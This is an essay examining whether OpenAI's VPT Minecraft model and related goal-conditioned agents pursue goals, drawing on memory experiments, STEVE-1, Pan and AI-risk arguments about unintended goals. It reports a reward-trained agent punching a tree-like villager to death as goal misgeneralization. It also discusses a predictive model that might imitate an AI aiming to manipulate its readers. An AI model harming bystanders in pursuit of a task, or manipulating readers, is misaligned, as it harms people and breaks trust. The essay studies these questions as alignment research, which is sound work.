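The foundation model almost certainly has a context length of 128, though Baker and colleagues state that figure only for their reinforcement learning. They say the foundation model's three sizes share one architecture, with layers of different widths. CraftJarvis' *Source code for minestudio.models.vpt.body* (2024) reads its settings from OpenAI's model files, in one example from a foundation model's file, and its comments describe a stored memory 128 frames long.

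### Plans that the game world can hold

The effects of earlier actions last longer in the game world than in the model's memory. Logs stay in the row of carried items, a hole stays dug, and a crafting table stays where the player put it. When these are on screen, the model can predict what a player would do next, as in the mixture formula, without any record of how they got there. Jucys and colleagues compare VPT to Clive Wearing, a musician whose amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory but who could still play long piano pieces.

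Suppose the model starts digging a shaft straight down through dirt. After half a minute, the frames from when it started can no longer affect it. But it now has dirt on every side and daylight only above, and most players in that position either keep digging or climb out. If most of them keep digging, the model probably will too. It could spend a minute in the inventory menu and then resume digging, because the shaft would still be there.

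Suppose the model passes a village three minutes into a Minecraft day. A person might plan to come back at dusk, about seven minutes later, to sleep in one of the beds. By dusk the model has taken 8,400 more actions, 16 times as many as its memory can span. If the village is out of sight, the model is no more likely to head for it than if it had reached the same spot without passing the village.

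The model can continue a plan it didn't begin if the plan's progress is stored in the game world. Jucys and colleagues gave the reward-trained model enough logs for a crafting table at the start of a run. In most runs, the model crafted with the logs and carried on with its task, although it had not chopped them itself. On the first try, however, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees, and the researchers then needed more than 500 runs to see this happen again.

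Jucys and colleagues present such trials as anecdotes, but the usual outcome suggests that the model can choose its next step based on what it is carrying, without a record of the earlier steps.

Forgetting is therefore an unlikely explanation for the foundation model's unused logs, because a newly collected log normally appears in the row of carried items and stays on the screen as a reminder. In the tests by Hafner and colleagues, the model had about 50 minutes left, on average, after getting its first log. Its low success rate with planks works out to making them about once per 107 minutes of carrying logs, assuming a steady rate and ignoring logs lost by dying.

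Death removes the record in the inventory as well. A person would often run back for their belongings, which disappear after five minutes, but after 25.6 seconds the model has no record of having died. With an empty inventory, its situation is much like the start of a new game. If it carries no plan of its own, it should act like someone who has just started playing. Nobody has published a comparison of its behavior after deaths and at the start of runs.

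### Memory experiments on the reward-trained model

Jucys and colleagues examined how the reward-trained model uses its memory. Each of its four attention layers has 16 heads, which weight past frames separately. For each of the first 1,000 frames (50 seconds) of a run, they plotted the largest weight that any of the 64 heads gave to each of the past 128 frames. During those 50 seconds, the model went from chopping a tree to making a stone pickaxe.

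Throughout, some attention heads attended strongly to the last three or four frames, about a fifth of a second. Others kept attending to a few earlier key frames for as long as these stayed in the window. The key frames included those where a dirt block broke, a cobblestone block broke, and the game's pop-up message appeared after the model made a stone pickaxe. Right after the model placed a crafting table, several heads attended to earlier frames of the inventory menu.

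The researchers suggest that key frames help the model recognize which part of its task it has reached, but they call this speculative. A large attention weight shows that a layer drew on a frame, but the frame may not have changed the model's action. Other observations suggest that the model does use past frames. For example, it copes well when items are in parts of the inventory it can see only with the menu open.

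To measure the effect of memory on actions, the researchers inserted a single frame of the inventory screen at the 50th step of a run and left the other frames unchanged. One attention head attended mainly to the inserted frame until it left the window. After that, the model's action probabilities still differed from the original run's, but only by about 0.1 per cent.

Information from beyond the window can therefore affect the model's actions, as its design allows, but it made almost no difference in this test. Even if a shift of 0.1 percentage points lasted for all 384 frames remaining before the 25.6-second limit, it would change fewer than one action on average. A single out-of-place menu frame is an unusual input, though, and a real event might have a larger effect.

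In another test, they replaced 128 frames with plain red, starting at frame 150. When the normal picture returned, the model was facing a tree, and its probability of attacking rose to nearly 100 per cent within a few frames. Its probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover. This might mean that memory matters more when the right action is less obvious, which is also when an intention would make the most difference. But the red frames stayed in the window for another 6.4 seconds, so they may themselves have disturbed the model's less certain choices.

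Finally, the researchers cleared the memory at every step, so the model had only the current frame. It barely reached a tree, slowly chopped one log and crafted nothing. Even basic skills evidently depend on memory, perhaps because a still image doesn't show which way the cursor is moving. This test doesn't show how far back the useful memories go, since it removed the last fifth of a second along with everything older. To find out, the researchers could have cleared only the frames more than a second old.

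The limits on memory carry over to the foundation model because it has the same design. Its reliance on the latest frames probably carries over too, since it also has to aim at trees and move a cursor. It is less certain that the foundation model uses key frames in the same way. Reward training favoured keeping track of progress, because under Baker and colleagues' settings a reward 50 seconds away still counted for 37 per cent of its full value. The foundation model has to keep track of progress only where this helps it predict a player's next action.

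A more direct test would be to save one run in which the foundation model had been digging and another in which it had been walking, swap their memory caches, and continue each run many times. If the intention was in the cache, the model in the hole would tend to stop digging and try to walk away. If the model was instead taking its plan from its surroundings, it would keep digging.

### Skill Boundary Detection

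*Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about a closer relative of the foundation model. The researchers cut long Minecraft recordings into clips that each show one skill, to train agents to follow instructions. Their method, Skill Boundary Detection, runs VPT over recordings of people playing and marks a boundary where VPT's prediction error jumps. It draws on a psychological theory that people perceive a new event when their predictions start to fail.

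The researchers ran the early-game model, which learned only by imitation, over about 1,000 hours of recorded play by OpenAI's contractors. At each frame, the program computes the same loss as in imitation training. If the loss exceeds the average since the last boundary by more than 18, the program marks a new boundary, clears the model's memory and starts a new average. It can also mark boundaries at events the game records, such as the last in a series of chopped logs. Using both kinds of boundary, the researchers obtained 130,000 clips averaging about 26 seconds.

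They make three assumptions about players:

1. **Players rarely switch skills.** At any step, the probability of a switch is below 1/*K*, where *K* is a large number.
2. **Players act confidently.** With probability above 1 − *δ*, the player takes an action that has a probability above *c* under their current skill.
3. **A switch produces a surprising action.** The first action after a switch is much less probable under the old skill than the player's earlier actions typically were. The ratio is less than *m*/2.

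From these, Deng and colleagues prove a theorem about the ratio of the next action's predicted probability to the typical probability of the earlier actions. This ratio very probably stays above one bound if the player continues with the same skill, and very probably falls below another if the player switches. The second bound is lower than the first when *c* > *m* and (*K* − 4)*c*² > 2, so a threshold between them can separate the two cases. For example, with *K* = 500, *c* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1, the ratio stays above about 0.20 while a skill continues and drops below about 0.06 at a switch. It drops because the new action is improbable under the old skill and a switch is itself improbable.

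The researchers chose the threshold of 18 by considering the length and content of the resulting clips, and the theorem doesn't justify it. With natural logarithms, a gap of 18 means that the action was about 66 million times less probable than usual. If players switch about every 26 seconds, *K* can be at most about 520, and the theorem can't guarantee a jump of more than about 6. The theorem also guarantees less as a clip gets longer, because its result for a switch after *t* steps holds with probability above 1 − *tδ*. If *δ* is 1 per cent, that guarantees nothing after 100 steps, or five seconds.

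To test whether the clips made better training material, the researchers used them to retrain two existing agents: GROOT, which takes a video clip as its instruction, and STEVE-1, which can take text. The original agents had learned from clips cut without regard to content. On 12 short tasks, such as hunting sheep and collecting wood, the retrained GROOT did better than the original by an average of 63.7 per cent, and the retrained STEVE-1 by 52.1 per cent.

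These are averages of relative changes, so an improvement from 19 to 44 per cent on one task counts as a gain of 132 per cent. GROOT's results ranged from a 9 per cent decline on one task to a 167 per cent gain on another. The way the clips were cut may not explain all of STEVE-1's gain, because the researchers also switched its training data to early-game recordings that suited the tasks better.

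GROOT did 36 per cent better than the original using only boundaries from the game's log of what players did. It did another 5 per cent better than that using only boundaries from jumps in VPT's prediction error. The jumps were therefore at least as useful as the log for dividing up the recordings.

### Whose activity the model tracks

These results suggest that the early-game model keeps track of the player's current short activity. When a player stops chopping and turns towards a sheep, the model is still predicting chopping, so its error jumps. If its predictions didn't depend on the activity in progress, cutting the recordings at these jumps would probably be no better than cutting them at arbitrary points.

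But the model could get the same result by a simpler method. *An Open Model for Real-Time Video Game Playing* (2026) discusses causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on something that accompanies an action without causing it. For example, a driving model learns to brake when the brake lights are on, because the two occur together. In Minecraft, a swinging arm and cracks in a block are signs that a player is already attacking. A model that simply continued whatever was happening on the screen would predict chopping well and give a low probability to its stopping, without representing what the wood was for.

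The method's weaknesses fit this explanation. Deng and colleagues found that it often cuts fights into many short clips because actions change quickly, though the player may be trying to win throughout. Prediction error also tends to miss the boundaries around crafting, because the mouse doesn't move abruptly. So at least some jumps in prediction error reflect changes in movement rather than purpose.

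Whichever explanation is right, the experiment doesn't test for a lasting aim. Clearing the memory at each boundary prevents the model from using earlier frames to connect one activity to the next. If a player chops wood and then digs up dirt for the same house, the method may put the two activities in separate clips, even though the player's aim hasn't changed. The average clip length of 26 seconds also doesn't measure how long an intention lasts in the model, because it depends on the threshold and the logged events.

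In these recordings, the contractors are also the ones acting. The model only predicts their actions, much as a chess spectator can predict White's next move without wanting White to win. In free play, the model's predictions determine what happens, but chopping can lead to more chopping even if the model has no aim beyond chopping.

Researchers could measure how long activities last in free play by labeling them by hand or from the game's event log, then compare their lengths with those in human play. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the foundation model. Researchers couldn't simply apply Skill Boundary Detection with the same model, because the model would seldom sample an action to which it assigned an extremely low probability, even when changing activity.

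## What changes when a goal is supplied

Free play alone can't show whether VPT has no goal or pursues one badly. It helps to compare the foundation model with closely related models that researchers have given a goal, whether by adding an instruction to the model's input, training it on footage of people who all had the same task, or rewarding it for results.

In the mixture formula, an instruction *c* acts as extra evidence about the player's intention *g*:

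$$p(a \mid h, c) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid h, c)\, p(a \mid h, g)$$

Here *p(g | h, c)* is the share of players with intention *g* among those with history *h* whose footage comes with the words *c*. The model still imitates players, but the words change how much weight it gives each kind of player. The words also stay in the input at every step, so the model's short memory matters less than it would for an intention formed during play.

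### Captions as instructions

People who record Minecraft videos often say what they are about to do. About 17,000 hours of OpenAI's footage had closed captions, which Baker and colleagues used to train a version of VPT that takes text as input. They started from the middle-sized foundation model and cut the captioned videos into 30-second chunks. They paired every frame in a chunk with everything the player said during those 30 seconds, plus the line before and the line after. Another OpenAI model converted the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small extra network fed these into VPT just before its attention layers.

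The text attached to the first frame of a chunk includes words spoken half a minute later. The speaker might be announcing a plan, describing something that has just happened, or talking about something unrelated to the game.

The researchers tested each of seven sentences in 1,000 five-minute episodes. With "I'm going to explore" or "I'm going to find water", the model traveled significantly farther from its starting point. It collected more seeds when the sentence mentioned seeds, more oak logs when it mentioned wood, and more dirt when it mentioned dirt or digging.

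Only the sentence differed between these sets of episodes, so it must have caused the change in play. The captioned model can play more like a wood-gatherer or more like an explorer when told which to imitate, so it doesn't always play like an average of everyone. It may have learned some of the distinction between the two from the extra training.

The sentences didn't always work. Baker and colleagues couldn't use them to make the model gather flowers or hunt, although the foundation model does both in free play. Perhaps the sight of a flower or an animal prompts these actions, and the model never learned to connect them with a stated plan. When the researchers watched episodes with the sentence "I'm going to make a house", they also saw no more progress towards a house than with other sentences.

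In another test, Baker and colleagues put the model in front of a crafting window with various materials and told it in text which item to make. The text had no significant effect on what it made. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe and it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. They think it was following what players usually craft next with those materials.

The mixture formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that 95 per cent of players with these materials make the stone pickaxe and 5 per cent make the wooden one, and that the words "wooden pickaxe" are five times as common in the captions of the second group as in those of the first. Adding those words to the caption then raises the probability of a wooden pickaxe from 5 per cent to only 21 per cent. A person following the instruction would make the wooden pickaxe, but the captioned model uses the sentence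 as evidence, weak in this case, about which player it is imitating.

The crafting test also shows that the captioned model can make tools once it has the materials and an open crafting window. Baker and colleagues give no success rate, and their largest foundation model might do worse than the captioned model. Still, the result suggests that part of VPT's difficulty in free play is reaching that point.

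### How STEVE-1 takes a goal

OpenAI considered its captioned model too hard to steer for practical use. *STEVE-1*, by Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, describes a more effective method, which cost about $60 in computing.

They take a recording, pick later moments in it at random, and treat what was on the screen at each of those moments as the goal of the play that led up to it, so the method doesn't depend on what players say. If a stretch of play ends with the player breaking a log, it becomes an example of how to break a log, even if the player didn't mean to break one. Researchers call this hindsight relabeling.

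Lifshitz and colleagues represent goals with MineCLIP, an existing model that converts short Minecraft videos and written phrases into comparable lists of numbers. Each goal is MineCLIP's list for 16 frames (0.8 seconds) of video. They feed this list into VPT alongside every frame and continue training with the imitation loss on about a month's worth of play. Nearly three quarters of this play came from OpenAI's contractors and the rest from VPT models playing by themselves. For typed instructions, a second network converts the text into the kind of list that MineCLIP produces for video.

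Even after this training, the model often ignored its goal and did what it would have done without one. The researchers therefore amplify the goal's influence, using a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the goal *z* and another without it. The program then combines the two:

$$p_{\text{guided}}(a) \;\propto\; p(a \mid h)\left(\frac{p(a \mid h, z)}{p(a \mid h)}\right)^{1+\lambda}$$

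The fraction measures how much the goal raises or lowers the probability of an action, and *λ* sets how much to exaggerate that change. Suppose the goal of getting dirt raises the probability of digging from 10 to 15 per cent. The model then digs 15 per cent of the time with *λ* at 0 and 74 per cent with *λ* at 6.

STEVE-1 performed best with *λ* between about 5 and 7, collecting 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did with *λ* at 0. At 0, the model imitates players who were about to reach the goal. At 6, it can pursue the goal more single-mindedly than any of those players did, so its persistence comes partly from the formula and partly from imitating people.

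### What the instruction adds

Lifshitz and colleagues compared STEVE-1 with VPT's early-game model, not its foundation model, playing freely in short early-game episodes. When given the relevant instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as many logs, and it traveled 4.3 times as far. The dirt ratio is so high mainly because the early-game model collects so little dirt, about one block per episode or less.

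The two agents differ in more than the goal. STEVE-1 also trained on the contractors' recordings, which come from the same game engine as the test. Of the starting points the researchers tried for STEVE-1, a reward-trained version of VPT generally worked best.

A fairer comparison keeps the network the same and changes only the words. In tests by Lifshitz and colleagues, STEVE-1 collected an average of 0.7 blocks of dirt when told to "break a flower" and 9.2 when told to "get dirt". When told to "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt", it collected 26.7. The instruction clearly matters, but a person wouldn't dig three times as much just because the request was repeated in different words. The longer text probably produces a list of numbers closer to those for videos of digging.

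STEVE-1 also collected 4.4 times as many logs as OpenAI's captioned model, even though the captioned model had twice as long. Together with the comparison above, this implies that the captioned model, told to chop wood, collected only about 1.1 times as many logs in five minutes as the early-game model did in half the time with no instruction. OpenAI counted only oak logs, the most common kind, so the true ratio may be somewhat higher. Even so, changing whose videos the model imitated seems to have increased wood-gathering at least as much as telling the model to gather wood.

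In free play, the early-game model got less than a quarter as far as STEVE-1 did when instructed to travel. Lifshitz and colleagues describe running around and exploring as VPT's default behavior, but a model trying to see as much new territory as possible would presumably have got farther, unless its short memory kept it going in circles.

### Planks need logs first

STEVE-1 is much worse at goals that take several steps. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked it to make planks or build a tower starting with nothing, it almost never succeeded. When they asked for logs first and then switched the request to planks after a fixed time, it made planks in 70 per cent of episodes. When they asked for dirt and then a tower, it built the tower in 50 per cent.

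STEVE-1 could evidently both collect logs and craft planks, but when asked for planks it did not fetch the logs first. If it had planks as a goal in the full sense, it would look for logs whenever it had none. The researchers had to work out the order and give it each step in turn.

In one partial exception, after more training, STEVE-1 started to gather logs and build a small tower when the researchers showed it a tower as its goal. They think this was because the tower in their example video was made of logs. The goal therefore included a picture of the material, which may have been enough to start the model chopping.

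### Two pairs of clones

In a more controlled comparison, Hafner and colleagues trained two clones from scratch on the same recordings of OpenAI's contractors. One also received a label for its current task, chosen from a set of 20, such as mining a log or crafting a stick. The other had no task input, like VPT in free play. In the test, the labels followed a fixed list of 25 steps: get ten logs, make 20 planks, craft a table, place it, and so on, ending with mining diamonds.

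They then did the same with a second pair of clones, which started from a world model, a network already trained to predict what happens next in Minecraft video. The table gives the share of 1,000 hour-long episodes in which each clone obtained an item.

| Item | Clone from scratch, no task | Clone from scratch, with task | World-model clone, no task | World-model clone, with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
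| Log | 71.4% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 99.6% |
| Crafting table | 63.8% | 93.5% | 90.6% | 99.1% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 33.8% | 86.5% | 77.3% | 97.3% |
| Stone pickaxe | 8.8% | 53.8% | 38.4% | 89.4% |
| Furnace | 4.0% | 16.2% | 28.0% | 51.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Giving the clones a task helps more with items further along the technology tree. For clones trained from scratch, it makes the success rate 1.5 times as high for a crafting table and six times as high for a stone pickaxe. Each item depends on the ones before it, so a small advantage at every step compounds into a large one.

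Much of the time saved comes at the start. The clone without a task took 11.9 minutes on average to get its first log, while the clone with a task took 1.8. After that, the clone without a task was no slower. Its average time for a wooden pickaxe was about 7 minutes later than for its first log, compared with nearly 10 minutes for the clone with a task, whose list required it to collect extra logs and planks first. These averages cover only successful episodes, which makes the clone that failed more often look better than it was. But they suggest that the label is especially useful for getting a clone to start on the trees. The recordings show people doing many things besides chopping wood, and a clone without a label has no information about which of them to imitate.

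The clone without a task is the one to compare with VPT's free play. It made a crafting table in 64 per cent of episodes, against 1.7 per cent for the foundation model, even though it got a log less often and took longer to get one. The two differed mainly in what they did after getting a log. The clone made a crafting table in about nine in ten of the episodes in which it got a log, compared with about one in 50 for the foundation model.

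A model can therefore reliably craft tables from its logs without being given a goal, so most of VPT's shortfall in crafting must have another cause. Several differences could explain it. The contractors' recordings contain the actual keypresses and come from the game engine used in the test. Hafner and colleagues also gave their agents 640-by-360-pixel images, while VPT sees only 128 by 128, which makes the small squares of the crafting grid much harder to hit.

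The choice of footage may also have mattered. Hafner and colleagues trained these clones only on stretches of play in which a contractor accomplished one of the 20 tasks, so the clone imitated goal-directed play even though it received no goal as input. Such footage contains little aimless wandering, and a player who chops a tree usually goes on to use the wood.

Starting from a world model can also make up for the lack of a task. The world-model clone made a furnace in 28 per cent of episodes without a task, while the clone trained from scratch did so in 16 per cent of episodes with a task.

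### Imitating people with the same task

OpenAI itself also supplied a goal through its choice of footage for further imitation training. Compared with the foundation model, the model trained further on early-game footage makes 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, and collects 4.3 times as many logs. The model trained further on house-building footage makes 213 times as many crafting tables and 59 times as many planks, and collects 7 times as many logs.

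Baker and colleagues measured these multiples against the foundation model in free play. The house model's rate of about 40 tables an hour is far above the contractors' own, but that figure holds only if the foundation model's average of 0.19 is the right baseline.

The other multiples provide a rough check. Forty tables require 160 planks, which come from 40 logs. If the house model gets that many, those multiples imply that the foundation model averages at least 2.7 planks and 5.7 logs an hour. That is plausible, since it gets a log in most hours and planks in nearly a third of them.

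A house needs one crafting table, or perhaps two. The recordings that the house model imitates may contain more tables per hour than ordinary play, because each recording starts in a new world and lasts at most 20 minutes. If contractors made one or two tables every 10 to 20 minutes, they would make 3 to 12 an hour, still far below 40.

The length of the test may explain the excess. The contractors had ten minutes to build their house, but the model plays for an hour. Long after a contractor would have finished, the model repeatedly has wood and no record of what it has already made. If it then does what contractors do with wood at the start, it will make another table, or a whole batch. In that case, the house model has learned a habit that helps people build houses, but it repeats the habit whether or not it needs another table.

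Baker and colleagues also saw the house model raid villages and hunt animals more often than the foundation model, although they had asked the contractors only to build a house. The contractors may do these things more than other players, or the model may have become better at everything after training on footage from the test engine.

### A goal supplied by reward

OpenAI trained a version of VPT with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues call its behavior "very consistent". It gets an iron pickaxe in about 80 per cent of episodes and diamonds in about 20 per cent.

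This model has essentially the same design and short memory as the foundation model, so those limits can't be the whole reason the foundation model wanders. A VPT network can stick to one long sequence of steps if its training has favored that sequence strongly enough.

The model might do this because it is aiming for diamonds. It might instead have learned a chain of routines triggered by what is on the screen, so that it chops when it sees a tree, crafts when it sees logs, and digs when it sees a pickaxe. In ordinary play, both explanations predict the same actions. Jucys and colleagues put the model into unusual situations where the predictions could differ, though they regard the results as anecdotal.

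In one test, the researchers gave the model an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. In training, a diamond had earned it about 20 times as much reward as a log. It went for the tree in the first run and the diamond in the second. Two runs are too few to establish a preference, because one diamond in two runs is compatible with the model choosing diamonds anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent of the time.

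More runs wouldn't settle the matter either. A diamond pickaxe takes two sticks as well as three diamonds, and the player needs a crafting table to make it. An agent aiming for one would still need wood, so it could sensibly start with the tree. Giving the foundation model an iron pickaxe next to a tree would have the same problem. A more informative test would record whether the model came back for the diamond after collecting the wood it needed.

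The runs in which the model started with logs are ambiguous too. It usually crafted with them, as an agent trying to make a pickaxe would, but a routine triggered by the sight of logs would do the same. On the first attempt, the model dropped the logs to look for trees, which makes little sense if it was trying to make a pickaxe. This was so rare in the later runs that either its appearance on the first attempt was a coincidence or that run was different in some way.

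### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues noticed that a computer-controlled Minecraft villager dressed in brown and standing under leaves looks rather like a tree. They held one still with invisible blocks, put leaves and logs above it, and started the reward-trained model nearby. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, the model punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. It may have attacked in other episodes without killing the villager.

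Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. But the experiment doesn't show that the model had a new goal. It could have been trying to get wood, as usual, and mistaken the villager for a tree trunk. It could also have no goal of getting wood, only a routine of attacking brown things under green ones.

The number of punches is evidence that the model was following a routine. Hitting a villager never produces a log or the cracks that spread across a block as it breaks, so someone who wanted wood would soon notice that something was wrong. But in one run that the researchers recorded, the model punched the villager for a few seconds, then stopped by itself, looked up and chopped the real logs above. It may have stopped because it wasn't getting any wood. However, a log takes about three seconds to break,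 and a player who has broken the lowest log of a tree normally looks up for the next one, so the model may just have been repeating that sequence.

The network treats villagers and trees differently. In front of a real tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99 per cent. When the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99 per cent, the model left the villager alone and chopped a tree. It made a wooden pickaxe, then got stuck trying to dig through the grass, because the restriction also blocked attacks it needed.

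They also tried placing a villager on each side of the model, both under leaves. In about 100 runs from the same starting point, it went left and right about equally often. In several runs it went to neither and ran to some trees farther away, and in one it turned round and walked away. Even a very consistent model is unpredictable when two options look equally good, which is another reason to distrust any experiment with only a few runs.

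A better test would be to give the model a tree it can't break. A model with the goal of getting wood should eventually give up and try another tree, even with the first still in front of it, while a model with only a routine should keep hitting the trunk as long as what it sees still fits the routine. Jucys and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Goal-driven agents in 2026

Some newer Minecraft models are trained with goals from the start. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) presents Pan, which has 4 billion parameters and is given its goal as a frame of video. The company's example goals include extending a cobblestone wall, getting out of the snow, and adding a wooden floor to a house. Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, wrote in an online discussion that Pan had trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video.

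Like STEVE-1, Pan learns by treating later frames as goals for earlier ones. VPT and STEVE-1 learn which action a player took, but Pantograph's method learns from video without recorded actions. It can use this video to learn a value function, which estimates roughly how likely the player is to reach the goal frame from the current one. The model then learns how to act from a smaller set of recordings with known actions.

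Supplying a goal changes what a model can learn from a player who fails. VPT copies a detour as readily as a direct route. A value function can estimate that the detour made reaching the goal less likely, so an agent that uses it can avoid the detour even if most players took it. Pantograph says that Pan can reach goals it never specifically trained on. In the online discussion, the developers conceded that Pan is much less consistent than the scripted characters in today's games.

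Agents built on general-purpose language models can now also work out the intermediate steps themselves. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four agents in a new survival world with the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. The agents wrote programs to control their characters, so they didn't have to move a mouse cursor to a small square. They also shared a memory and could message one another.

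Nobody gave them a list of steps or assigned them roles. They had stone tools after six minutes and iron tools after 14, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They died 605 times along the way and often had to recover one another's belongings before continuing.

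## Whether free play is evidence about goal-seeking in trained systems

The agents that killed the Ender Dragon had a goal because people gave them one. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI concern unintended goals that a system might acquire as a by-product of becoming capable. VPT's foundation model looks like a counterexample, since it learned many skills and nobody has demonstrated that it has a goal.

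### Three reasons to expect goals

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival, then looks for gaps in it. The argument starts from the premise that such systems are likely to be goal-directed. Grace gives three reasons people believe this. Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies will want them. Training may produce them even when nobody intends it. And a system with somewhat inconsistent goals may come under pressure to make itself more consistent.

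VPT's free play is evidence only about whether training produces goals unintentionally. It can't show whether systems make themselves more consistent, because the model's weights are fixed during play. OpenAI later rewarded the model for making diamond pickaxes, and other teams added goal inputs, which supports the argument that people build goal-seeking systems because they are useful.

Grace also notes that "goal-directed" can mean different things. A system that would try to control everything has to be close to a utility maximizer, which always does whatever best serves a single set of preferences. A much less consistent system could still be useful. Grace imagines a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", that reliably tidies a house. There is no reason to expect this machine to find strange new ways to tidy, or to keep tidying in unfamiliar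 circumstances. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing systems more like this machine than like utility maximizers. VPT's tree-chopping would fit that description, though no experiment has shown that VPT has only reflexes.

### The argument from VPT

The case for treating VPT as a counterexample goes as follows:

1. The foundation model learned varied skills, from chopping trees to pillar jumping.
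2. Nothing in its training rewarded outcomes in the game.
3. Its free play shows no lasting aim.
4. So a system can become competent without acquiring an objective.

Nobody appears to have published this argument about VPT, but people have made the general version about language models, which also learn by predicting what a person did next.

One good example is enough to show that competence can come without an objective, but it doesn't refute the claim that training tends to produce objectives. AI Impacts describes the wider argument about AI risk as quantitative, depending on such things as how many badly motivated systems there are and how capable they are. A single model that plays Minecraft provides little evidence about those numbers.

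### Predicting agents without being one

The general argument draws heavily on the simulator view, which spread among AI safety researchers in 2022 as a way of thinking about GPT-3 and similar language models. On this view, the trained network is like a set of physical laws, and the characters in its text are like the things that obey those laws. The same laws govern rocks and people, and people's plans are not part of the laws. Similarly, a language model can write a villain's scheme and then the villain's defeat. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, broadly accept a central claim of this view, that a good predictor can simulate agents with all kinds of goals.

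VPT never played the game during imitation training, so training never favored actions that made later predictions easier, such as standing in a dark hole, where the next keypress is easy to guess. If the network had the goal of predicting accurately, as someone might argue, we would expect it to take such actions. Early versions of VPT did stand still most of the time, but a habit of repeating the previous action explains that without any such goal.

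Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, ran a small test of the distinction between a model and the agents it imitates. The training data was an artificial encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article contained ten statements by a single author and did not state the author's type.

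Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and let it write its own. Of the new articles, 31 per cent fitted an A author, 33 per cent fitted a B author, and 36 per cent fitted only an author who believed both sets. If the network had often switched authors partway through, far more than a third of its articles would have mixed the two sets. A simple classifier identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token (unit of text). When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A statements 89 per cent of the time.

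So the network's text reflected one author's beliefs within each article, but no consistent set of beliefs across articles. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole isn't an agent with something to communicate, though it can easily be made to act like one. Keeping to one author throughout an article corresponds to the fixed player in the mixture formula. The network could do this because an article was short enough for it to keep track of, whereas an hour of Minecraft is far longer than VPT's memory.

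Andreas describes a similar result in a larger model, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Researchers were able to make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit's value. Researchers could study VPT in a similar way by asking players to record what they were trying to do, then checking whether a classifier can predict this from the network's internal state. If it can, the network represents the player's intention, but that wouldn't mean the network has that intention itself.

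### Short skills and long plans

The first premise is weaker than it sounds, because the foundation model's skills are short and unreliable. Its longest known sequence of dependent steps ends with a crafting table, which it seldom makes. People who worry about AI goals are thinking of systems that can carry out long plans and get around obstacles. An objective may be very useful for doing that, even if a model doesn't need one to hit a tree.

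A better example might be the clone that Hafner and colleagues trained from scratch without task labels. It made a wooden pickaxe, which the foundation model never did, in about a third of its hours of play. But it was trained only on footage of people accomplishing tasks, so it had more purposeful behavior to copy. That makes it harder to argue that its competence had nothing to do with anyone's goals.

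Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect that a model trained only to imitate people would become more capable than the people it imitates. If they are right, developers who want superhuman systems will need something besides imitation, so the absence of goals in imitators will matter less.

### Goals learned from the players

VPT learned by imitating players who were pursuing goals, though it was not rewarded for outcomes. Baker and colleagues say that a behavioral cloning model "must learn to infer intent". Training can therefore favor a network that represents goals, even though the loss has no term for them.

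Hubinger and colleagues develop this point for language models. People make plans that last for years, so a model that predicts people well should contain a mechanism for long-term planning. At first the model might use it only to predict people's actions. Further training could then repurpose the mechanism to choose the model's own actions, which may be easier than building one from scratch.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" considers several things a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics and a simulator that picks one person at a time to imitate. The paper argues that neither description will probably hold for models at or above human level, because predicting people should take some optimization, and because what people do depends on their surroundings, which the model must therefore represent too. VPT is far below that level, so it remains a serious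 possibility that VPT is a loose collection of heuristics.

VPT's memory is short, so machinery for long-term planning would probably have helped it little. If training did build any lasting aims into its weights, they are most likely ones that nearly all players share, such as staying alive.

A pure predictor, with no goal of its own, could also be dangerous because of whom it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues note that the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was a pair of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. Likewise, a model asked for work beyond human ability may predict what an advanced AI would write, including an AI whose goal is to manipulate its readers.

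VPT learned from uploaded videos of people playing, but later Minecraft models have learned from AI play. About a quarter of STEVE-1's training data came from VPT models. This is harmless when the AI being imitated only chops trees, but if it were more capable, its goals would matter.

### How much a weak model can show

Failing to find an aim is informative only if we would probably have found one had it been there. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that training tends to produce lasting aims. Suppose that, if it does, researchers had an 80 per cent chance of noticing an aim in VPT by now, and that otherwise they had a 1 per cent chance of mistakenly reporting one. Having seen no such report, that person should lower the probability that training tends to produce lasting aims to 17 per cent. If the chance of noticing an aim was only 10 per cent, they should lower it only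 to 48 per cent.

The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Nobody has published experiments that test whether the foundation model has an objective, and its clumsiness could hide one. It also lacks the memory to follow a long plan formed during play, so we wouldn't expect to see it follow one even if training often produces planners.

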